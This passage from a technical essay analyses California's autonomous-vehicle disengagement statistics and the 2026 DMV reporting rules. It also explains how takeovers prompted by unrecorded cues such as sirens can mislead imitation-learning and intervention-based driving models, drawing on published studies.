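| Banerjee and colleagues | Waymo sample, 2014–16 | About half |
| Boggs and colleagues | 5,731 kept from 159,840, 2014–18 | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9,511 with a classified cause and initiator, 2014–20 | 82% |
| Khan and colleagues | Reports for 2022 and 2023 | 86% on average |

The last figure is also the best available for the year Ward studied. The shares increase down the table, but this does not show that drivers were taking over more readily, because the studies covered different companies and excluded different reports, and companies changed how they recorded the initiator.

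### From "driver-initiated" to a reason

Zhang and colleagues infer from their figure of more than 80% that the drivers either felt uncomfortable about what the car was doing or took over as a precaution because they did not trust it enough. Their own classification supports a much weaker conclusion. Of 7,761 driver-initiated disengagements, 5,493 (71%) had a stated cause in the automated system, such as its control or planning. Only 1,534 (20%) were in the category for the driver, which includes discomfort. Even if all of those drivers lacked trust, the other four fifths of the disengagements had a different stated cause.

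The emphasis on trust came partly from the categories, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a review of what makes people trust automation. They also found a statistically significant relationship between who initiated a disengagement and its cause. Some of that relationship is true by definition, because a driver's discomfort cannot make the system disengage itself. The human factors category, which includes discomfort, contains 1,871 disengagements initiated by drivers and one initiated by the system. Without that category, the test statistic (chi-squared, which grows as the counts depart from those expected by chance) falls from 572 to about 42. That would still be significant if the entries were independent, but companies wrote many of them from the same templates.

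Later publications repeated the inference about trust. Ward cites it as further support for earlier studies that had also blamed a lack of trust. DEKRA's *Many Causes for Disengagement from Highly Automated Driving* repeats it but includes a second explanation for a slight rise in driver-initiated disengagements between 2014 and 2019. It quotes Thomas Wagner, who suggests that confidence may have stagnated or fallen, or that drivers may have come to understand the system's limits better. A driver who has learned that the car cannot hear sirens will rightly take over sooner when one approaches.

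According to Song and colleagues, Dixit and colleagues (2016) found that months with many system-initiated disengagements also had many driver-initiated ones, and took this as a sign of the drivers' trust in the cars. But both numbers also tend to rise when a company drives more miles in a month.

Boggs and colleagues found that a disengagement was more likely to be driver-initiated on streets and roads than on freeways and interstates. Ward takes the lower share of system-initiated disengagements on streets to mean that streets pose fewer unforeseen challenges for the software. Another explanation is that city streets have more sirens, parked vans and glances from other road users than freeways, so a driver may take over before the system detects a problem.

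Readers also can't safely infer that perception failed. Suppose a driver stops for an ambulance's siren in a car without microphones. The company could classify the cause as perception because the car did not detect the siren, as planning because the car was going to keep driving, or as another road user because of the ambulance. Each choice is defensible, so the published share of disengagements attributed to each cause depends partly on how each company usually classifies them.

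Attributing a takeover to a prediction error, the largest category in Khan and colleagues' study, is especially uncertain. A driver may take over because a pedestrian walking towards the kerb is looking at her phone, and the company may then report that the car predicted her path incorrectly. If the car predicted that she would stop at the kerb and she does, its prediction was right, though the driver still had good reason to act. The company can check the recording to see what she did next, but someone with only the report cannot.

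"Test driver" in the initiator field isn't enough to conclude that the driver lacked trust or that perception failed. A researcher would need to know what the driver had noticed, and whether a more trusting driver would have left the car alone, before attributing the takeover to a lack of trust. Showing that perception failed would require knowing what there was to perceive.

### When the rate falls but the software stays the same

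The disengagement rate, the number of disengagements divided by the distance driven, depends heavily on what companies count. Banerjee and colleagues' data average one disengagement every 210 miles, while the full set that Boggs and colleagues started with averages one every 23 miles. Excluding the 147,000 entries from two companies would change the second figure to one every 286 miles. The true distance for the remaining companies would be somewhat shorter, because this calculation still includes the two companies' miles.

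The number of disengagements per crash varies just as widely, from 127 in Banerjee and colleagues' data to 178 in Favarò and colleagues' and 1,289 in the full set from Boggs and colleagues. Readers can also mistake this ratio for the chance that a takeover ends in a crash. Song and colleagues write that 0.8% of the disengagements in Banerjee and colleagues' data led to crashes, which matches the result of dividing all 42 crashes by the 5,328 disengagements. But they also report that only 23% of those crashes involved a disengagement, which would lower the figure to about 0.2%.

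Even a company that always counted the same events could report a falling rate without improving its software. The rate can be written as

*R* = *S* × *q* + *A*

where *S* is the number of situations per 10,000 miles that worry the driver, *q* is the share of them in which the driver takes over, and *A* is the number of disengagements that the system starts by itself. The software affects all three, but *q* also depends on the driver and the employer's instructions.

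Suppose *S* is 80 and *A* is 20. At first, the company tells its drivers to take over as soon as they have doubts, so *q* is 1. It then tells them to wait two seconds. In 50 of the 80 situations, the car handles the problem safely within that time, and the drivers take over in the other 30. Suppose also that one in 10,000 early takeovers ends in a collision, compared with one in 1,000 late takeovers, which leave the driver less room to react.

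| | Take over at first doubt | Wait two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated, per 10,000 miles | 80 | 30 |
| System-initiated, per 10,000 miles | 20 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | 100 | 200 |
| Share initiated by drivers | 80% | 60% |
| Collisions after driver takeovers, per million miles | 0.8 | 3 |

Although neither the software nor the drivers' opinion of it has changed, the disengagement rate halves and drivers initiate a smaller share of disengagements, as if they trusted the car more. Collisions after driver takeovers become nearly four times as frequent.

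The disengagement rate may also rise while the software improves, if the company makes its drivers more cautious. Waiting to take over is less useful when the driver has noticed something the car's sensors haven't detected. Two more seconds give the software time to respond to a cyclist it has already detected, but not to a siren the sensors can't pick up.

Comparisons over time are therefore most reliable within one company, on the same routes and under the same takeover instructions. California's reports do not contain enough information to confirm that the routes and instructions stayed the same.

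### The 2026 rules

The California DMV originally planned to keep disengagement reports. Its draft rules, open for comment from 25 April to 9 June 2025, included a section on them, and the industry collectively opposed expanding the requirement. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied a revised draft in December 2025, the DMV instead supported replacing disengagement reports with reports of takeovers that respond to system failures. It adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026.

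The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company testing with a safety driver to report each takeover made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking and monitoring the road. Such a failure is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from reliably sustaining its part of that work. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

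Companies must report every month, including months with no failures. Each entry must include the date, the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause. Unlike the old rule, the new one has set categories for the cause, including software, hardware, weather, construction, other emergencies and the actions of other road users. The DMV can ask for more information about an event, such as camera footage and sensor data from up to 30 seconds before it. Sound is not among the examples, though the list is not exhaustive.

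Companies must report these failures regardless of simulation results, even if a replay ends without a collision.

Companies had argued to the DMV that disengagements were less directly connected to safety than system failures or immobilised vehicles, because drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons. The department agreed, concluding that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights and that the new data would reflect actual performance instead of "operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

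There is a good case for the change, because publishing disengagement totals could make a careful company look worse and encourage it to wait longer before taking over. In the worked example, the more cautious policy produced twice as many disengagements and far fewer collisions. The new rule largely removes the incentive to wait, but it also removes precautionary takeovers from the public record and ends a series of reports that went back to 2014. A better form could have kept these records by separating malfunctions, precautions and routine deactivations.

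The California Legislature had earlier considered a bill, AB 3061, that would have extended disengagement reporting to cars in commercial service as well as those under test. According to the law firm Covington, the California Teamsters union has threatened to challenge the 2026 rules in court, and prominent state and federal politicians have pledged to undo them. Covington does not connect this opposition to the end of disengagement reporting.

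The rules took effect on the day they were adopted, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice for manufacturers, but the new reporting duties began 120 days later, on 26 August 2026. The last annual report under the old timetable was due on 1 January 2026 and covered the year to 30 November 2025. Driver takeovers between the end of November 2025 and late August 2026 therefore seem to fall outside both systems, unless the DMV made separate arrangements. A chart that combines the old and new figures will show a sharp drop unrelated to the cars' performance.

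### What happens to the siren

Suppose again that a safety driver hears an ambulance and brakes at a green light. If the car is working as designed, there is no malfunction, so the company would normally have nothing to report, even if the takeover prevented a collision. The old rule probably did cover such a takeover.

Whether a takeover prompted by a siren counts as a response to a malfunction may depend on the car's equipment. If a broken microphone leaves the car unable to respond reliably to emergency vehicles, the takeover fits the definition. If the microphone works but the software fails to recognise the siren, the company has to decide whether one missed siren means that the system can't reliably do its job. If the car was built without microphones, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though the car is less able to respond to sirens than the other cars.

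The company must also know why the driver took over before it can decide whether to report the event. Under the old rule, a company that misunderstood the reason could still list the takeover with the wrong cause, but under the new rule it may omit the takeover entirely. For example, if a reviewer sees only a driver braking at an empty junction and attributes the braking to nerves, the DMV will receive no entry to question. A reviewer can also wrongly blame the software and report a malfunction that never occurred.

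Other reports are unlikely to fill the gap. California now also collects data on hard braking, but only on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour and while the car is in autonomous mode, so braking by a driver who has already taken control would not count. For braking that does count, the DMV asks only which type of object the automated system recognised as the trigger, because manufacturers objected to the labour of reviewing events by hand. The US government's standing order on automated vehicles, which California uses for its own collision reports, covers crashes, so a driver who prevents one by stopping for a siren does not generate a report.

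## What a model learns when the driver's cue is missing

A takeover that never appears in a public report can end up in a training set without the cue that prompted it, such as a siren. The harm depends on how often this happens, what else the data contain and how the training team uses the takeover.

### A siren the model cannot hear

Suppose a company's cars approach green lights 10,000 times, and a siren is audible on 200 (2%) of those approaches. The safety driver takes over and brakes on 190 (95%) of the approaches with a siren, and on 98 (1%) of the remaining 9,800 for other reasons. That makes 288 takeovers, or 2.88% of all approaches, and 66% of the takeovers involve a siren.

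If the approaches look alike apart from the siren, a model without audio input has to treat them all the same way. Trained to copy the driver on all 10,000 approaches, it would brake at each one with a probability of 2.88%. Braking this rarely would hardly disturb traffic, but the model would drive on at 97% of the approaches with a siren.

Because takeovers are rare, a training team may give them extra weight. If each takeover counts as much as 20 ordinary approaches, the probability of braking becomes

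20 × 0.0288 / (20 × 0.0288 + 0.9712) ≈ 0.37

The model now brakes at 37% of green lights, with or without a siren. On the 9,800 approaches without a siren, it stops about 3,650 times, compared with 98 for the driver. It still drives on at 126 of the 200 approaches with a siren.

| | Brakes when there is a siren | Brakes when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 95% | 1% |
| Model without sound, no extra weight | 2.9% | 2.9% |
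| Model without sound, takeovers weighted 20 times | 37% | 37% |
| Model with sound, no extra weight | 95% | 1% |
| Model with sound, takeovers weighted 20 times | 99.7% | 17% |

The missing siren explains only part of the unnecessary braking. Even if the siren is recorded, the same weighting makes the model brake on 17% of approaches with no siren. On those approaches, the driver's odds of braking are 1 to 99. Leaving the siren out of the data multiplies those odds by about 2.9, while the weighting multiplies them by 20. An engineer whose model brakes at green lights should therefore check the weighting before looking for a missing cue.

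The weighting is also easy to undo after training by dividing the model's odds by 20. A model with audio input then returns to 95% and 1%, but a model without it returns to 2.9% in both situations. Any weight that makes the model without audio brake more often for sirens also makes it brake equally often everywhere else.

How the car responds to a 37% probability of stopping depends on the type of model. A model that outputs a single speed and is trained to minimise squared error will output the average of what drivers did. Averaging stopping with driving at 12 metres per second gives about 7.5 metres per second, with or without a siren, although no driver in the data did this. A model that always picks the more probable action drives on every time, and would instead stop at every green light once the weight reached 34. If the siren is recorded, the same rule works well even at a weight of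 20, because the probability of stopping is 99.7% with a siren and 17% without one, on either side of one half.

### When other data can replace the cue

The siren case assumed that nothing else in the data revealed the ambulance. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) use a car horn to show how much depends on that assumption. Their car has no microphones, but the argument applies to any cue missing from the training data.

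In their example, *F*, *B* and *S* stand for what is in front of the car, behind it and to its side. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn, *H*, sounds when an odd number of them are 1, which the "exclusive or" sign ⊕ expresses:

*H* = *F* ⊕ *B* ⊕ *S*

The driver acts (*X* = 1) when the horn sounds and does nothing (*X* = 0) when it is silent. The reward is 1 if the action matches the horn and 0 otherwise, so the driver always gets 1. A learner without access to the horn signal can do equally well if the data include all three views, because together they determine whether the horn sounds.

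Without the side view, the learner sees only the front and rear. When the front is 1 and the rear is 0, the horn sounds if the side is 0 and stays silent if the side is 1. These two cases are equally likely and look identical to the learner, so whatever it does is right half the time. The same is true of every other combination of front and rear. Every possible policy therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, down from 1, and more data of the same kind would not raise it.

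This example is deliberately extreme, because two of the three views are no more useful than none. On a real street, partial evidence usually helps. Suppose other cars visibly pull over on 60% of approaches with a siren and 1% of those without. With takeovers still weighted 20 times, a model with camera views of those cars but no audio would brake on 68% of approaches with a siren and 27% of those without, instead of 37% of both.

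*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a model that learns to imitate drivers from drone footage of a highway. The footage captures the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers used. In a simplified version with binary variables, the drivers earn a reward of 1. A model that accelerates exactly as often as they did in each recorded situation earns 0.5, because it accelerates at the wrong moments.

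They also prove when imitation of a single decision is certain to work. The condition uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it influences. Let *X* be the driver's action, *Y* the result and *Z* a set of recorded quantities that the model can use before acting. Removing the arrows that leave *X* gives a reduced diagram, *G*ₓ. Imitation is guaranteed to succeed if, and only if, some choice of *Z* satisfies

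(*Y* ⊥ *X* | *Z*) in *G*ₓ

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, once *Z* is known, nothing connects the driver's action with the result except the effects of the action itself. The model should then copy how often the driver chose each action for each value of *Z*. Success here means that the model's results have the same distribution as the driver's in every world that fits the diagram. Statisticians call this a backdoor condition, because it rules out connections that enter *X* from behind.

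If the siren isn't recorded, an approaching ambulance confounds the training data, because it makes the driver brake and also makes braking the right thing to do. Recording the siren removes this confounding. An unrecorded cue that influences only the driver doesn't cause the same problem. For example, if a driver sometimes takes over out of boredom, those takeovers can't be explained from the recorded data, but boredom is unrelated to whether an ambulance is coming. A model that copies such takeovers at the same rate gets the same results on average.

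Adding recorded data can also make imitation worse, as Zhang and colleagues found in another version of the highway problem, where the hidden tail light influenced the driver and a car on the left, and the weather influenced both the left-hand car's braking and the driver's result. A model that used only the front car's speed matched the distribution of the drivers' results almost perfectly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. Adding the left-hand car's braking to the inputs raised the difference to 0.2937. Because that braking depended on the weather, the model's actions did too, although the drivers had not adjusted to the weather.

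A missing cue may also matter only in some circumstances. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) uses the example of a missing speed limit. A model trained without it drives at an average of the speeds people chose under different limits, which is too fast on winding roads and too slow on highways. But in heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect how fast people drive, so the model can copy them safely. By the same reasoning, a missing siren should distort what a model learns from takeovers less at a red light than at a green one, because the driver has to stop at the red light anyway.

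All these guarantees depend on the diagram, which somebody has to draw. Kumor and colleagues list this as a main limitation of their method. The limitation is serious for takeovers because a team that has never thought of sirens will leave them out, and the condition may then seem to hold.

### Several decisions in a row

A driver approaching a junction makes many decisions, each affecting the next. Statisticians already had a backdoor condition for sequences of actions, designed for estimating their effects. Kumor and colleagues show that satisfying it does not guarantee successful imitation.

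Their counterexample has two hidden coin tosses, *U*₁ and *U*₂, each 0 or 1. The driver's first action, *X*₁, copies the first coin. A recorded signal then appears, *Z* = *U*₁ ⊕ *U*₂, and the driver's second action, *X*₂, copies the signal. The reward is 1 if *X*₁ ⊕ *X*₂ equals *U*₂. The driver always succeeds, because the first coin appears in both actions and cancels out. A model can copy the second action perfectly, since the data include the signal, but has to guess the first. When it guesses wrong, the first coin no longer cancels and the reward is 0, so the average reward falls to 0.5.

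The older condition does not account for this because it treats the second action as fixed from outside. But the model chooses that action from the signal, which contains some information about the coin the driver used to choose the first.

The stronger condition works backwards. It puts the model in charge of the last decision, redraws the diagram with the inputs the model would really use, and then checks the decision before it. If *G*ᵢ is the diagram redrawn for decision *i*, each decision has to satisfy one of two requirements:

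- (*Xᵢ* ⊥ *Y* | *Zᵢ*) in *G*ᵢ, once the arrows leaving *Xᵢ* have gone; or
- *Xᵢ* no longer has any influence on *Y* in *G*ᵢ, because later decisions make it irrelevant.

The second requirement gives a car that cannot detect sound a chance to recover. Missing a distant siren may not affect the result if the car sees the ambulance in time to stop. At 12 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres to stop. If a building hides the ambulance until the car is 10 metres from the junction, the car cannot stop before the junction.

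When the condition fails, the imitator may still perform almost as well as the expert. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams and compared the expert's average reward with the imitator's. For a diagram in which perfect imitation was impossible, the average difference was 0.19%. The coin and horn examples are worst cases, designed to prove that a guarantee is impossible. How close a particular junction comes to the worst case depends on how much the hidden cue changes what the car should do.

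### Cues only the driver has and noise nobody notices

An action in the log can also have causes that the driver did not know about. A gust of wind may push the car sideways and jerk the steering wheel, and the log then contains a steering movement that nobody chose. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate these influences in one equation. With the letters changed slightly, it is

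*a* = π(*s*, *u*) + *n*

Here *a* is the recorded action, *s* is the recorded situation, *u* is a cue that only the expert has, and *n* is noise that neither the expert nor the model observes. The function π describes how the expert drives. A siren belongs in *u* and the gust in *n*. The distinction matters because a model should try to infer the siren but should not learn to imitate the gust's effect on the action.

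Recent history can help a model when the cue is missing. If a siren has been audible for ten seconds, the traffic may already have begun to slow, and a model that uses the last ten seconds can respond to the slowing. At best, it can produce the average of what the expert would have done given that history. But a model that simply copies actions from recent history also learns the noise, because a gust affects both the car's recent movements and the present steering.

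Shao and colleagues avoid this by using older history. If gusts last two seconds, the present gust cannot have affected the car's movements from more than two seconds ago. Their method learns to generate likely versions of the present from that older history, then fits the expert's actions to those versions. Longer-lasting noise requires older history, which contains less information about the expert's cue.

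They also prove a limit on how far the model's total reward can fall below the expert's over *T* steps:

shortfall ≤ *T*²(*cεν* + 2*δ*)

The first term combines the training error *ε* with *ν*, which measures how weak a guide the older history is, and *c*, a constant for the noise. The second contains *δ*, the part of the expert's private information that the history does not reveal. More data can reduce *ε*, but 2*δ* remains. The formula gives an upper limit, so the real shortfall may be much smaller.

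The researchers tested the method on simulated airline pricing and three simulated robots, not on cars. In the robot tasks, the expert knew a changing target speed that the data omitted. The method came closer to the expert than the alternatives did. But in the airline task, when the noise lasted 20 steps, it did little better than a method that ignored the expert's private cue.

Takeovers are difficult for any method based on history. When a person has been driving all along, a foot easing off the accelerator may show that the person has heard something. Before a takeover, the software is driving, so the history contains none of the driver's actions and only the surroundings can reveal the cue. The method also assumes that noise is added to the action, which suits a steering angle better than a decision whether to take over.

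### Why causal confusion is a different problem

A model can also fail when its inputs include the driver's cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. One model learns to drive from images of the road and a dashboard with a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well but is useless when the model drives, because the light stays off until the model brakes. The second model has to rely on the road and drives well.

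They also cited an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, in which one model received the car's past positions and the other did not. The model with the history predicted recorded driving better, but when driving in the game it averaged 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other model, and covered about half the distance.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the two problems within one framework, with the road hazard as the hidden factor behind both the braking and the light. According to the paper, earlier work on causal confusion assumed that the hazard was visible or embedded in the data. That assumption holds in the brake-light example, where the model has the pedestrian in its images but relies on the light instead, so removing the light helps. In the siren example, removing data cannot help because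 the input the model needs is absent.

The two problems also tend to produce different test results. A confused model predicts recorded driving well but drives badly. A model whose inputs don't include the siren can't reliably predict the takeovers even in recordings, no matter how many examples it trains on, unless another input correlates with them.

In a takeover log, the frames after the driver brakes for a siren show a car that is already slowing. If the model receives the car's speed but no sound, the falling speed may be the best available predictor of further braking. The model would then learn to keep braking once something else had started the braking, and in the log, this would look like a correct response to the siren.

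### An expert that ignores what the learner cannot see

When the expert driver is simulated, researchers can measure the effect of a knowledge gap between expert and model by closing it. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this in the driving simulator CARLA. The expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that drives with perfect knowledge of the simulated world, and the model TFv5 learned to copy it from camera and lidar data. PDM-Lite braked for road users that TFv5 could not see, and passed close to others because it had their exact speeds.

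The researchers changed the program so that it ignored moving road users and traffic lights outside the model's camera view. The model was given no explicit speed limit, so the new program also drove no faster than the typical speed of surrounding traffic, which the model could observe. It left more room for oncoming cars when turning, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and braked for visible hazards nearby even when it had not predicted a collision.

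The researchers then trained the same model on the same amount of driving by the new program, LEAD. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

| | Long routes (about 2 km) | Short routes (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite's own score | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD's own score | 73 | 96.8 |
| Model trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
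| Model trained on LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |

The model's score on long routes rose by half, a gain of 11.5 points, although the new expert drove no better than the old one. Each trained model's score is an average over three training runs. On long routes, the runs varied by about 4.4 points with the old expert and 1.5 with the new one, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The smaller gain on short routes makes sense because penalties multiply and the model has fewer opportunities to make mistakes on a short route.

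This is good evidence that a knowledge gap between expert and learner can hurt the learner's performance, but the researchers changed several things at once. Some of the improvement may come from wider safety margins or slower driving in the rain, which would help a model with imperfect perception even if no cue were missing. The experiment does not show how much of the 11.5-point gain came from ignoring hidden road users.

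Nguyen and colleagues also studied a cue that resembles a driver's private plan. The expert knew the whole route, while the model received only one point ahead. When a revised model received the previous, current and next points, its score on short routes rose from 87.3 to 89.3. On long routes it rose from 40.7 to 42.1, which is within the variation between runs. The best model, with more data and sensors, reached 62 on the long routes, 11 points short of the expert.

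A company cannot treat a safety driver like PDM-Lite, because telling the driver to ignore sirens would be dangerous. Instead, it has to close the gap by giving the model more of the information the driver had. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to human drivers.

### Takeovers as penalties

A training team can treat the takeover as a penalty and let the model find its own way to avoid it, instead of training the model to copy the driver. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the model to brake at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation altogether. The method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an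 intervention and 0 to every other step.

Learning from interventions in this way works only if their timing carries information about the model's mistakes. Luo and colleagues assume that experts are more likely to intervene when the model acts badly, but they also tested random interventions. On a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen, their method scored 78 on average when a simulated expert intervened for poor actions and 35 when it intervened at random. Behavioural cloning scored 54. Random interventions also lowered the method's scores on two tasks with walking and hopping robots, though it still beat cloning there.

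A model without sound cannot distinguish a takeover for a siren from a random takeover at a green light, so it associates the penalty with whatever it can see. Suppose that one in nine of the 10,000 approaches is near a hospital, and that a siren is audible on 10% of those and 1% of the others. The driver then takes over on 10.4% of approaches near the hospital and 1.9% elsewhere. The model learns that continuing to drive near hospital signs is more than five times as likely to bring a penalty as doing so elsewhere. This has some value as a warning, but nine out of ten approaches near the hospital have no siren. In a town where ambulances use a different road, the signs would not be a useful warning.

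Several driving methods assign the penalty in a similar way. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalises only the moment when the person steps in, on the assumption that people do so only when the model behaves badly. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) also charges the first step of a takeover, and sets the cost by comparing the two actions:

cost = 1 − (*a*_car · *a*_human) / (‖*a*_car‖ ‖*a*_human‖)

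Each action is a list of control values, such as steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If the car is accelerating gently in a straight line and the driver brakes for a siren, the cost is 2, the maximum. Barely touching the brake would give the same cost, because the formula ignores the size of the actions. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the same kind of comparison. The formula measures how much the driver disagreed with the car but doesn't account for the reason.

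Penalties also don't specify what the model should do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor that intervened when the lander descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the lander learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. A car could similarly avoid takeovers by waiting at green lights, though only until the driver got tired of waiting and took over.

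They explain this mathematically. A model can avoid interventions only by acting correctly if the supervisor intervenes whenever it departs from the best action. But when the supervisor intervenes only for one particular mistake, many behaviors avoid intervention, most of them useless, and the penalty doesn't favor any of these over the others.

A reward for making progress would discourage the car from waiting, but would not indicate when an ambulance is coming. Suppose that an unnecessary stop carries a penalty of 1, that a takeover carries a penalty of *P*, and that stopping always prevents the takeover. A model without the siren in its inputs should then stop at every green light if 0.0288 × *P* is greater than 1 (*P* above about 35), and at none if *P* is lower. A model with the siren in its inputs would stop at green lights only for sirens at any value of *P* between about 1.1 and 100.

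Pronovost and colleagues propose a different remedy, which penalises both interventions and large departures from the original model. Staying close to that model preserves useful skills that the penalty for interventions does not teach, such as landing. The method outperformed RLIF across several simulated tasks, especially when interventions carried little information, and it did better when they came late or contained errors. The supervisors were programs, so the results do not show how the method would work with human drivers. If the original model drove through green lights without responding to sirens, staying close to it would preserve that fault too.

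A drop in penalties is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. The company in the earlier example reduced takeovers just by telling its drivers to wait two seconds. A model trained under the new instruction would receive fewer penalties for the same behaviour, including some of the behaviour that led to collisions. To find out whether the model has become safer around ambulances, the team has to test it on approaches where an ambulance is coming and count collisions and blocked ambulances as well as takeovers.

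## Choosing which takeovers to train on

Before training, a team has to decide which takeovers to include and what the model should learn from each. It can keep every takeover, discard those with no visible reason, correct the driving that the model copies, or build takeovers in simulation. Research groups have tried all four, and most of their models drove better afterwards. But none tested its method on real takeovers known to have an unrecorded cue, so the effect on those has to be inferred from the algorithms.

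### Keeping every takeover

The simplest approach is to train the model to imitate every recorded takeover. This improved the model Ren and colleagues used, but not in every kind of scene. The model passed more of the rebuilt scenes at junctions and in left turns, but five fewer of the 245 scenes in which another vehicle cut in.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, also kept every takeover but used each one as a comparison. Their model first drove through reconstructed traffic scenes in a virtual-reality simulator. When it crashed or got stuck, the team replayed the scene for a safety driver wearing a headset, who took over if a hazard arose. Each takeover gave two actions for the same scene, the driver's (*y*⁺) and the model's (*y*⁻). The model assigns each action a score *g*, which depends on the observation *x*, and the probability that it prefers the driver's action is

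*P* = σ(β[*g*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *g*(*x*, *y*⁻)])

where σ turns any number into a probability and β controls how strongly a difference in scores counts. Training raises *P*. This method, direct preference optimisation, needs no hand-written reward.

The finished model had a driving score of 72.18 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, and completed 50% of the routes on time without a violation. It did better on both measures than the models Fang and colleagues compared it with.

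In this experiment, it was reasonable to treat every takeover as the model's mistake, because the driver only saw scenes in which the model had already failed. Takeovers in street logs may not be the model's mistake. If a driver brakes at a green light for a siren, the resulting pair ranks braking above driving on at what looks like an ordinary green light. Approaches without a takeover produce no pairs, so no comparison favours driving on. A penalty for departing from the original model would limit the damage, but Fang and colleagues say only some implementations include one.

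The simulator also recorded where the driver was looking at the moment of the takeover. A reviewer could use this to tell which pedestrian mattered, but a car with no driver would not have this data.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a way to get more comparisons from each takeover. The person sees the software's predicted path and decides whether to intervene. If they do, the software predicts the next *L* states its own action would have led to, then stores the person's action as the better one in the current state and in each predicted state, which gives *L* + 1 comparisons. This makes sense when the driver brakes for a stationary lorry, because braking is right all the way up to it. When the driver brakes for an ambulance's siren, some of the predicted states may be inside the junction, and the model then learns to prefer braking there too, where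 stopping could block the ambulance.

### Discarding takeovers without a visible reason

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used takeovers from robotaxis being tested in Beijing and Guangzhou. The recordings contain the motion of the car and surrounding road users, along with a detailed map. To find the reason for a takeover, their software searches for a road user behaving in a way the driving model has rarely encountered.

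A network trained on the model's past experience predicts 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second later, and the software fits a probability distribution to them. If the road user's real position had a probability below 0.01%, the software marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. The software searches back from the disengagement and treats the first unfamiliar moment as the start of the reason for the takeover. If every road user behaved as expected, it classifies the takeover as a **casual disengagement** and discards it.

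When the software does find a reason, it rebuilds the scene in simulation and trains the model there by reinforcement learning. In some runs, the pedestrian or vehicle repeats the recorded surprise and then reacts to the car. In others, it starts reacting earlier, so the surprise usually doesn't happen. The mixture should teach the model to handle the surprise without driving as if it will happen every time.

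Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 scenes in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking car cut in sharply. They trained on fewer than 5% of the scenes of each type. The table lists results for crossing scenes first, then cut-in scenes.

| Training | Passed | Collided | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the log | 55%, 58% | 45%, 42% | 0%, 0% |
| Same method with a random start for the reason | 49%, 50% | 12%, 35% | 39%, 15% |
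| Start of the reason found by the software | 82%, 81% | 0%, 6% | 18%, 13% |

Finding the right moment matters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method keeps the model from becoming too cautious, but the last column only partly supports this. The model got stuck less often than with a random start, but more often than the model trained on plain replays, which never got stuck.

The group also tested how well the software recognises takeovers that should not change the driving model. They gave it 2,400 frames of ordinary driving and treated each as a casual disengagement. The software found no reason for a takeover in 2,221 of them (92.5%). In another test, the researchers put simulated rubbish in the car's path and used a program that could detect it, in place of a human driver, to stop the car. The software found no reason for a takeover in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%). Zhou and colleagues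 count these 568 results as correct because the fault lay in perception, not in the driving model.

Neither test used a real takeover prompted by an unrecorded cue. The test on ordinary frames included no takeovers, so it only measures how often the software detects something unusual in normal traffic. The rubbish test comes closer, because the simulated driver had a good reason to stop that was missing from the object list. The method discarded 94.7% of these justified takeovers. Discarding them avoids penalizing the driving model for an object it never received, but the company also has to send these cases to its perception engineers, because nobody will fix the fault if it files them as casual.

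The software also wrongly found a reason for a takeover in 7.5% of ordinary frames, and a real case contains many frames. If ten frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true chance is probably lower, but the software could still attribute a takeover prompted by a siren to a pedestrian who happened to speed up.

Counting only road users within 20 metres cut the false alarms from 179 to 7. However, a car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and firm braking, so a competent driver at that speed has to react to hazards more than 20 metres away.

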